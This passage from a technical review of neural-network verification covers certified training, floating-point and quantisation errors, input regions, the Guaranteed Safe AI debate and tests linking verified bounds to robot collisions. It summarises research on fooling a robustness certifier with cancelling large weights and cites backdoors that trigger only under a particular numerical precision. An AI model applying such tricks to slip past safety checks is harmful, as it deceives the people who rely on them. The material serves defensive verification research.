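4. If that difference is larger than a tolerance δ, go back to step 1 and leave the network alone.
5. Otherwise, adjust the price on a bound above 0.
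6. Take one gradient step on the network's weights, which lowers the classification loss and the penalties together. Rebuild A, a, C and c from the new weights and return to step 1.

The bound produced during training is not quite a proof, because S and Aᵀ(λ) − C agree only to within δ, so Soletskyi and Dalrymple recompute it with a standard solver at the end. They found that δ was the only setting that mattered much. If it is too large, the training bound drifts away from the true semidefinite bound and the finished network is unsafe. If it is too small, the scheme mostly refines the proof and hardly trains the network.

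With 40 inputs and two hidden layers of 120 units, training took 1,209 seconds on a laptop chip. The network has a proved recall of 1.0 on the inner sphere and an overall accuracy of 0.918. With 10 inputs, training took 48 seconds and accuracy was 0.969. With 5 inputs, accuracy was 0.918, so it does not clearly decline as the number of inputs grows. These are the best results from a search over settings, and a single run could easily do worse.

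The method's accuracy on nested boxes falls quickly as inputs are added, from 0.986 with two inputs to 0.881 with three, 0.825 with four and 0.617 with five. If the two classes are equally common, a network with perfect recall on the inner box and an accuracy of 0.617 misclassifies about 77% of the points in the outer class.

Soletskyi and Dalrymple suspect that the semidefinite bound is too loose on boxes to guide training. If the bound exceeds the true maximum by 2, for example, the maximum has to fall to −2 before the bound reaches 0. But the output also has to be positive on the outer box, which is only 30% larger. The network needs large weights to rise that steeply, and large weights tend to loosen the bound further.

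### Better networks or easier proofs?

On the spheres, at least part of the gain comes from the network itself making fewer errors. Ordinary training typically leaves errors on the inner sphere that an attack can find, and the ADMM networks provably have none there.

For image classifiers, the best test is to run both a verifier and an attack on certified and adversarially trained networks. De Palma did this with the CC-Dist networks and their teachers. The attack was AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble, and the verifier had up to 600 seconds per image.

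| Images and radius | Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4% |
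| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Certified | 43.8% | 32.3% | 32.6% |

The last column covers only the first 500 test images, which is how a certified accuracy can come out above the accuracy under attack.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified training beats adversarial training by 63 points in certified accuracy but trails it by 2.5 points in accuracy under attack. The true share of robust images for the adversarially trained network could be anywhere from about 1% to 73%. It is probably near the top of that range, because AutoAttack misses few failures in cases where a verifier can check it. For example, the AD-CERT network for 8/255 still classified 36.7% of images correctly under attack, and the verifier proved 35.8% robust. Attacks may work less well on adversarially trained networks, but they would have to miss a very large number of failures to explain a 63-point gap. Most of the advantage in certified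 accuracy therefore comes from certified networks being easier to verify.

Certified training still makes networks more robust than training on unaltered images alone. Melis and colleagues also trained a network to copy a robust teacher using only unaltered images. At 8/255, its standard accuracy was 81.3%, but its accuracy under attack was 0.5%, compared with 36.7% for the AD-CERT network. Adversarial training seems to improve robustness at least as much as certified training on these photographs, with better standard accuracy, but nobody can prove that it does.

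Handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3 are an exception. The verifier proved the AD-CERT network robust on 93.98% of the test images, while the attack reduced the accuracy of its adversarially trained teacher to 93.83%. The first figure is a lower bound on robust accuracy and the second is an upper bound, so the AD-CERT network is more robust on these test images, by at least 15 images in 10,000.

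### When a narrower output is only a flatter one

Once a bound is exact, training can lower it further only by changing what the network computes. In the example network, IBP is exact at b = 0, and any further reduction requires smaller weights on x1 or a lower constant.

Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, measured where this happens. Each of their networks subtracts one subnetwork's output from another's, and neither subnetwork's output can fall when an input rises. Evaluating both subnetworks at two opposite corners of an input box therefore bounds the network's output.

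The same function can have a wide or a narrow bound in this design, depending on how it is written. For example, the function 1 − |x − 1| rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 2. Its computed range is −2 to 2 when it is written as x − 2·relu(x − 1), but only half as wide, −1 to 1, when it is written as min(x, 1) − relu(x − 1).

Their loss adds β times the width of the output range to the squared prediction error. The table shows results for predicting the state of a system of water tanks. R² measures accuracy and equals 1 for perfect predictions. The width ratio is the width of the bound divided by the range of sampled outputs.

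| β | R² | Width ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9999 | 1.883 |
| 0.01 | 0.9998 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.9985 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.9852 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.8646 | 1.000 |

A small penalty removes nearly all the looseness in the bound with almost no loss of accuracy. Fingerhut and colleagues point out that a heavier penalty can then narrow the bound only by making the function vary less, and accuracy drops. On a second task, accuracy was slightly higher with a moderate penalty (0.988 against 0.985) but fell to 0.939 with the heaviest one. The experiments cover simple regression tasks with three seeds each, and the best β will differ elsewhere. Still, the width ratio is useful to plot during certified training, because if it stops falling while the bound keeps narrowing, the network itself is changing.

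### Checks outside the training loop

A second verifier is most informative if it is much tighter than the one in the loss. Exact search on the example network returns −0.5 for every b, which shows that the IBP bound fell only because the network became easier to bound. On networks too large for exact search, the attack value can be used instead. If it stays level while the training bound falls, there is no evidence that the worst output has improved.

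The second verifier also catches errors in the training bound, such as an ADMM tolerance that was too loose. It should share as little code as possible with the first, because a bug in shared code could affect both and go unnoticed. For example, alpha-beta-CROWN is built on auto_LiRPA, the library De Palma used to compute interval bounds in training. De Palma ran the final verification in a different framework, OVAL.

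Measuring on unseen data matters most for local properties, because training lowers the bounds around the training images and nothing guarantees the same elsewhere. The final measurement should use images that were not used to choose α, κ or the training radius. Measuring at several radii also helps, since many of these methods train at a larger radius than the one used for their reported results.

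A bound proved over a whole region already covers every input in it, so new inputs from that region can't strengthen the proof. They are still needed to measure accuracy.

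## Whether a better threshold means a safer system

A verified bound is a theorem about a formula, an input region and an output threshold. The deployed system runs a program instead of the formula, receives inputs that may lie outside the region, and can cause harm that the threshold doesn't cover. Any of these differences can mean that a better threshold doesn't make the system safer, even when the bounds are tight, the comparison covers enough seeds, and nobody has trained the network to lower its bound.

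### Rounding errors in the running program

Most verifiers treat a network as if it computed in exact real arithmetic. Computers usually run networks in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic (float32), which keeps about seven significant digits and rounds after every operation. The rounding errors are tiny, but they can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of the ReLU. In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as x rises, but in float32 it falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 when x goes from 15 to 15.000003.

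Large numbers that cancel make rounding errors much worse. Let B be 100 million, and rewrite the example network as

relu(x1 + x2 + B) + relu(x1 − x2 + B) − (2B + 2.5)

Both units are now always active, so in exact arithmetic the output is 2·x1 − 2.5, and its maximum on the square is still −0.5. But float32 numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding x1 + x2 to B leaves B unchanged. The 2.5 is lost to rounding in the same way, and the program outputs 0 for every input. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would prove a bound of −0.5, and the program would violate it on every input.

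Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, used this kind of cancellation to make a certifier give wrong results. The certifier computes a Lipschitz constant for the difference between each pair of class scores. It approves an image if the winning score leads every other score by more than that pair's constant times the radius. Murray added between 1 and 4 million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelled the addition in the output layer. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and the Lipschitz constants did not change. Murray then used an attack to search for false certificates, meaning approved test images with another image inside the radius that the float32 program classifies differently.

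| Images | L2 radius | False certificates, original network | False certificates, altered network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | none found | 24 (0.25%) |
| Clothing | 0.25 | none found | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.141 | none found | 370 (7.9%) |

The percentages are shares of the approved images, and the true figures may be higher because the attack can miss errors. On the original networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii below about 0.000002, too small to matter. Rounding is therefore a minor worry for engineers who verify networks they trained themselves, at least with this certifier, whose loose bounds leave room for small errors. It is a serious worry for anyone who downloads weights from a stranger. Murray also cites work by Szász and colleagues, who hid backdoors in networks that activate only under a particular numerical precision or order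 of addition.

Rounding can also make a counterexample disappear. Manino and colleagues translated networks from the verification competition into C code and reran the counterexamples that verifiers had found. They reproduced a violation for 206 of 208 properties.

Tight verifiers have less room for error. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) tested several on nine problems from a benchmark with known answers, after switching off the attacks that normally run first. alpha-beta-CROWN wrongly verified two unsafe networks as safe on a CPU and one on a GPU, and the GPU version of PyRAT wrongly verified two. With its attacks on, alpha-beta-CROWN had made no mistakes on the full benchmark of 100 problems in the 2025 competition. This suggests that the attack stage hides mistakes in the proof stage, which is a good reason to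 leave it on. However, nine selected problems can't establish an error rate, and the test doesn't isolate rounding as the cause.

### Quantisation

Quantisation stores a network's weights in fewer bits to save memory and time. The result is a new network, so the old proof no longer applies. Take this variant of the example network:

0.8·relu(x1 + x2) + 0.8·relu(x1 − x2) − 1.7

The network's maximum output on the square is −0.1, so it is safe. If quantisation rounds every weight to the nearest half, the two weights of 0.8 become 1 and the constant becomes −1.5. The maximum is then 0.5, and the network violates the property on 14.1% of the square.

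Verifying the quantised weights fixes this problem but doesn't remove the rounding error in the calculation itself, which is much larger with fewer bits. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates at radii from 0.0004 to 0.009, thousands of times larger than in float32. A certifier that allowed for the rounding approved no images. The worst-case relative error from adding n products is roughly n times the error of a single operation, which is 1/2,048 in this format. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the possible error is 1.5 times the size of the numbers in the sum. Actual errors mostly cancel and are far smaller, but a proof has to allow for the worst case.

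### Certifiers with machine-checked proofs

Ordinary bugs can do more damage than rounding. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, examined a certifier published by Klas Leino and colleagues. They took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which leaves the network's outputs essentially the same. A bug then made the certifier compute Lipschitz constants that were far too small. It reported that the network was correct and robust on 98.42% of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 1.58. An attack found errors within that radius for 8,682 of the images the certifier had reported as robust.

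Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks a program against a mathematical specification. The replacement computes with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic has no rounding errors. But its proof still assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic, and this is the certifier that Murray later fooled. The certifier also takes tens of hours to compute the constants for the CIFAR-10 network.

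Murray closed the remaining gap by working out how far rounding can move the outputs for any input within the radius, and requiring the winning score to lead by that much more. Computing the constants for the CIFAR-10 network now takes about 20 seconds, and each image then takes a few milliseconds. The table shows the share of test inputs approved. The last column uses extra measurements from running the network in 64-bit arithmetic.

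| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Particle physics data | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because rounding error grows with the size of the input values, which are very large compared with the radius. A network of the same design for handwritten characters lost only about one point. The loss also grows with width. On the physics data, it rose from 0.4 points with 128 units per layer to 5.9 points with 1,024. This certifier therefore puts the wider network at a disadvantage when comparing networks of different widths.

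The certifier rejected every false certificate Murray had found. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory behind the certifier, but the program is ordinary Python, so a bug could still make it unsound.

Tighter verifiers with the same protection are much less practical. Tsao and Talbot's solver, JET, rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. It made no mistakes on the nine problems but settled only two of them in five minutes each. PyRAT's CPU version, which rounds in the same way, settled one.

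Another approach is to verify the C code that runs the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 programs, including networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. Of the 225 wrong verdicts, 215 were false alarms and 10 were "safe" verdicts on unsafe programs. Among the tools that gave no wrong verdicts, ESBMC, which the researchers help to develop, had the most correct ones, with 162.

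For an ordinary float32 network, a reasonable precaution is to verify a bound slightly below the decision threshold and to compare the network's 32-bit and 64-bit outputs on many inputs. If the outputs differ by at most 0.00001 and the bound is 0.01 below the threshold, rounding in the network is unlikely to matter. This check doesn't prove that rounding is harmless, and it doesn't cover rounding in the verifier.

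### Regions that miss the real dangers

A proof covers only its input region, and the usual regions for images contain few of the changes that occur in real photographs. The largest radius in most CIFAR-10 experiments is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 levels. Brightening a picture by 5% of the full range changes every value by about 13 levels, and shifting it sideways by one pixel can change the values along a sharp edge by almost 255. Fog, snow and unfamiliar objects change a picture far more. An attacker can also go outside the region, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign.

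Choosing a better region is part of the answer. To cover changes in brightness, an engineer can add one number, t, to every pixel and let t range from −0.1 to 0.1. The verifier then has one input instead of 3,072, so it can easily split the range into small pieces. Rotation also depends on one number, the angle, but the pixel values depend on the angle in a more complicated way, so the verifier needs an extra relaxation. This approach works for any danger that a few numbers can describe, but nobody has such a description of every object that might appear on a road.

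Another answer is to have the controller check at run time whether each input is within its allowed range, and hand over to a simpler backup if one is not. The example network is safe on its square but fails outside it at x1 = 1.3, x2 = 0, where its output is 0.1. The check makes the proof useful even when conditions are less predictable than expected, provided the backup is safe and the sensors work.

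Run-time checks are less useful for image classifiers, because a new photograph almost never lies within a small radius of a test image. Lipschitz certifiers are fast enough to check each new picture, but passing the check only means that slightly altered copies would get the same answer. That answer can still be wrong, for example when the picture shows something absent from the network's training data.

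### Counterexamples that a person would relabel

An input region can also be too large. If a small change makes a badly written 0 look like a 6, the answer "6" is arguably correct, but the verifier still reports a failure. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens.

They ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, using three networks per dataset. To judge the counterexamples, they mostly used a panel of 9 or 13 other classifiers in place of a human expert. They counted a counterexample as a false alarm if about 30% of the panel gave the same answer as the network. They then checked the panel's decisions by eye for one network per dataset.

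| Images | Counterexamples checked | False alarms according to the panel | False alarms after the check by eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 695 | 48 (6.9%) | 79 (11.4%) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 615 | 12 (2.0%) | 35 (5.7%) |

(The paper gives 12.86% for the digits after the check, but its counts work out to 11.4%, which is consistent with its figure of 88.63% for genuine errors.) The researchers seem to have checked the images themselves, and the paper mentions no independent or blinded judges. The radius for the digits was also small, at 0.03. At 0.3, which is common in certified training, many more counterexamples might look like a different digit.

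The researchers then changed the property so that the network could give any answer the panel accepted for the original image. On the same digit network, the number of images with a counterexample fell only from 695 to 682, and the number proved robust rose from 294 to 307. After another check by eye, 660 of the 682 counterexamples were genuine. So most of the images with a questionable counterexample also had a genuine one within the same radius.

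Ambiguous images had little effect on the measured robustness of this network, which had no adversarial training. They could matter more later in training. If training removes genuine errors but not the false alarms caused by ambiguous images, those false alarms make up a growing share of the failures. Further improvement in the threshold may then mean that the network is failing to detect real differences between digits.

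### Harm that the property leaves out

A network can satisfy every property on a list and still cause harm that the list doesn't cover. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (Pore, Corsi and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with policies trained for a simulated surgical robot that pulls fat away from a kidney to expose a tumour. The properties limit how far the instrument may move in each direction during the approach and the retraction, so that it doesn't touch the spine or other organs.

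One policy was penalized during training for breaking three of the limits on the approach. A verifier then found no violations of those three limits, but the policy broke another limit on the approach throughout the input region tested. A policy trained without penalties broke that limit in 29.8% of the region. A second policy, trained on a different group of three limits, broke a limit outside its group in 100% of the region, compared with 11.3% for the policy without penalties. Someone who recorded only the three chosen limits would have seen a large improvement in the first policy and missed the increase in violations of the other limit.

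Pore and colleagues suspect that the policies compensated for one restriction by moving too far in another direction. The best remedy is to leave some properties out of training but still measure them. This catches harms that somebody anticipated, but not those that depend on people or equipment outside the model. For instance, an aircraft network may give the right advice, but a collision could still happen if the pilot misunderstands it.

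### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs to the surrounding system. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the fullest case for this. Their co-authors include Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex, and Christian Szegedy, who helped to discover adversarial examples. They argue that systems with a lot of autonomy, or in critical roles, need quantitative safety guarantees. Such a guarantee has three parts:

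- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model

In these terms, an output bound is a proof with almost no world model. A fuller guarantee for an aircraft controller would have a world model that includes the equations of flight and the other aircraft's possible movements. Its specification could be that the two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other. Such a guarantee is attractive because people can inspect and debate its assumptions, whereas a long record of successful tests leaves it unclear which situations remain untested.

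*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a supporter of the approach, answers its critics, particularly Andrew Dickson, who wrote a post on the limitations of formal verification, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. One common objection is that nobody can write the specification, because safety depends on the people and institutions around a system as well as on the system itself. For example, a rule for an AI that works in a biology laboratory would have to block the creation of a dangerous virus without blocking vaccine research, and experts can disagree about which experiments to allow. Critics also point out that nobody has proved that today's DNA synthesis machines can't make smallpox or that drones can't crash. Such proofs would be very valuable, so their absence suggests that they are very hard to produce.

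Critics also expect any provable bound on a large model to be vacuous, meaning so loose that it rules nothing out. Errors in simple bounds grow from layer to layer, as the earlier sections show. Graphics processors may also add numbers in a different order on each run, and a proof has to cover every order. The proof also has to assume that the hardware works as specified, but an attacker may be able to exploit faults in the chip.

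Supporters reply that nobody has to bound the large model, because it could write a smaller program or controller and a proof that the program meets the specification. A simple checker could then reject any program whose proof fails. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported that the success rate of automatic program verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI had to write both the program and its proof, it succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

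These results weaken the objection that proofs take too much work, but not the objection about specifications. It is fairly clear what a sorting program or a messaging protocol should do, but nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian. Critics add that developers who required a proof before every risky action would fall behind competitors who didn't. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that there may be other routes to a guarantee, such as extracting an understandable policy from a trained network.

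The objection about specifications is weakest for the systems where output bounds already work best, such as endoscopes and collision-avoidance systems. These have a few measurable inputs, and engineers can agree on many of the actions they must avoid. The objection is strongest for general assistants, because even people who want a guarantee would struggle to say what it should cover.

### The size of verified networks

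The largest network in the 2026 verification competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. The competition's vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, have at most 76,000. Leading developers mostly keep the sizes of their language models secret, but one version of Meta's openly released Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, about 2,900 times as many as VGG-16 and more than 5 million times as many as any of the vision transformers.

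Lipschitz certification can handle larger models, and Murray cites recent work that applies it to models with billions of parameters. But the certificate covers only small changes to an input, and it's unclear which small changes would matter for a language model. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and a verifier could let those numbers vary slightly. Most of the resulting lists wouldn't correspond to any text, and a rephrased request with the same meaning would usually differ by more than the certificate covers. So even a tight bound on a very large language model wouldn't show whether it refuses dangerous requests.

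### Violation rates and collisions

The most direct evidence would come from measuring both verified numbers and real accidents for the same networks. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, come close to this. They trained simulated wheeled robots to reach a target among obstacles, using four methods and ten runs of each:

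- CROP turns each collision during training into a new property and penalises violations of it.
- PPO-violation penalises violations of properties that people wrote in advance.
- LPPO sets a limit on collisions.
- PPO-cost penalises each collision.

A formal verifier then computed how often each policy violated five hand-written properties, such as not moving forward when an obstacle is close in front. The researchers also counted collisions in an environment that none of the policies had seen. The table adds up the five violation rates and gives the collision counts with their standard deviations. (The units of the rates are unclear in the paper, but the ranking doesn't depend on them.)

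| Method | Verified violations, fixed obstacles | Verified violations, moving obstacles | Collisions in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROP | 1.74 | 1.66 | 1.8 ± 0.9 |
| PPO-violation | 1.89 | 1.83 | 84.9 ± 28.6 |
| LPPO | 2.22 | 2.03 | 2.1 ± 1.6 |
| PPO-cost | 2.58 | 2.17 | 2.4 ± 0.5 |

CROP had the lowest verified violation rates and the fewest collisions, which is the best evidence here that lower violation rates mean a safer system. Without PPO-violation, the other three methods rank in the same order on both measures. However, PPO-violation had the second-lowest violation rates and about 35 times as many collisions as PPO-cost, which had the highest violation rates. Across all four methods, the rank correlation between violations and collisions is only 0.4, and four methods are too few to show that it differs from zero.

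The order of the other three methods is uncertain too. With ten runs each, the difference of 0.6 collisions between CROP and PPO-cost has a standard error of about 0.33, so it could easily be chance. The difference between CROP and LPPO is smaller than its standard error.

PPO-violation probably did badly because its training penalised violations of the same kind of hand-written properties that the verifier later tested. It could improve on those without learning to avoid other collisions. The collision count may also exaggerate how many separate accidents it had. A collision doesn't end an episode in this simulator, so a robot stuck against an obstacle can register many collisions.

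Marzari and colleagues also write that CROP's lower violation rates during training correspond to thousands of fewer collisions. For example, they equate an improvement of 5.87 percentage points with 11,740 fewer collisions. That figure is 5.87% of 200,000, apparently the number of inputs sampled to estimate the rate. It means the network would choose a forbidden action on 11,740 fewer sampled inputs, and it provides no further evidence about actual collisions.

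### Results from the surgical robot

The surgical-robot study compares a policy trained with penalties for all the limits, an early checkpoint from the same training, and a policy trained without penalties. Its verified violation rates are averages over eleven properties.

| Policy | Average verified violation rate |
|---|---|
| All penalties, end of training | 3.07% |
| All penalties, after 400 epochs | 39.31% |
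| No penalties | 27.02% |

The fall in the average violation rate from 39.31% to 3.07% fits the training record, where the policy's reward also rose after the early checkpoint. That reward includes the penalty for leaving the safe workspace or touching an organ. The policy exposed the tumour about as well as the one without penalties (0.41 against 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1), so it didn't become safer by giving up on the task. Although the average fell, the violation rate for one limit rose from 0% at the early checkpoint to 9.4% at the end.

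When Pore and colleagues ran the final policy for 1,000 episodes, it rarely entered the states where the verifier had found violations, so the violation rate was a poor estimate of how often the robot would fail. They describe the rate as an upper bound on the probability of a violation, but it isn't one, because a policy that spent all its time in the violating 3% of the region would fail constantly.

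The study can't show that lower violation rates mean fewer injuries, because it reports no collision counts for the finished policies and ran entirely in simulation. The learning curves average four seeds, but the paper doesn't report how much the violation rates vary between seeds. The penalties also targeted the same limits that the verifier tested, so a lower rate mainly confirms that the training worked.

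### What a proper test would look like

A proper test would measure the verified number first and then count accidents in a setting that played no part in training. The robot studies suggest a practical version, in which researchers could train policies with several methods and many seeds, save checkpoints at fixed steps, and verify them all with the same properties and time limit. They would then run every checkpoint in a different simulator, or on real robots in a padded room, and count collisions. Only some of the training methods should penalise the verified properties, to show whether the number still predicts collisions after training has optimised it.

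The test needs far more policies than the existing studies have. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 between the verified number and the collision rate, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 30 independent policies. A correlation of 0.3 takes about 85. Checkpoints from one run are not independent, so each policy must come from a separate training run. Each policy also needs enough episodes to estimate its collision rate. If a policy collides in 1% of episodes, 1,000 episodes would produce about 10 collisions, with a standard error of about 3, or 30% of the count. With 10,000 episodes, the standard error falls to about 10% of the count.

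A correlation with collisions wouldn't by itself justify the extra computation for verification, because reward, success rate or a quick attack might predict collisions just as well. The researchers should therefore use each measure to choose one checkpoint per run, and compare how often the chosen checkpoints collide. They should also include a violation rate estimated from random inputs, because proofs are worth computing during training only if they lead to safer checkpoints than sampling does.

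They should also record whether each collision began inside a region where a property was proved. If one did, the proof, the program or the property is wrong. If most collisions begin outside these regions, the list of properties is too short, and tighter bounds on the existing ones won't help.

The equivalent test for image classifiers compares critical radii with errors on new photographs taken in fog, at night or with damaged cameras. Several people should judge whether each counterexample is a real mistake, without knowing which network produced it.
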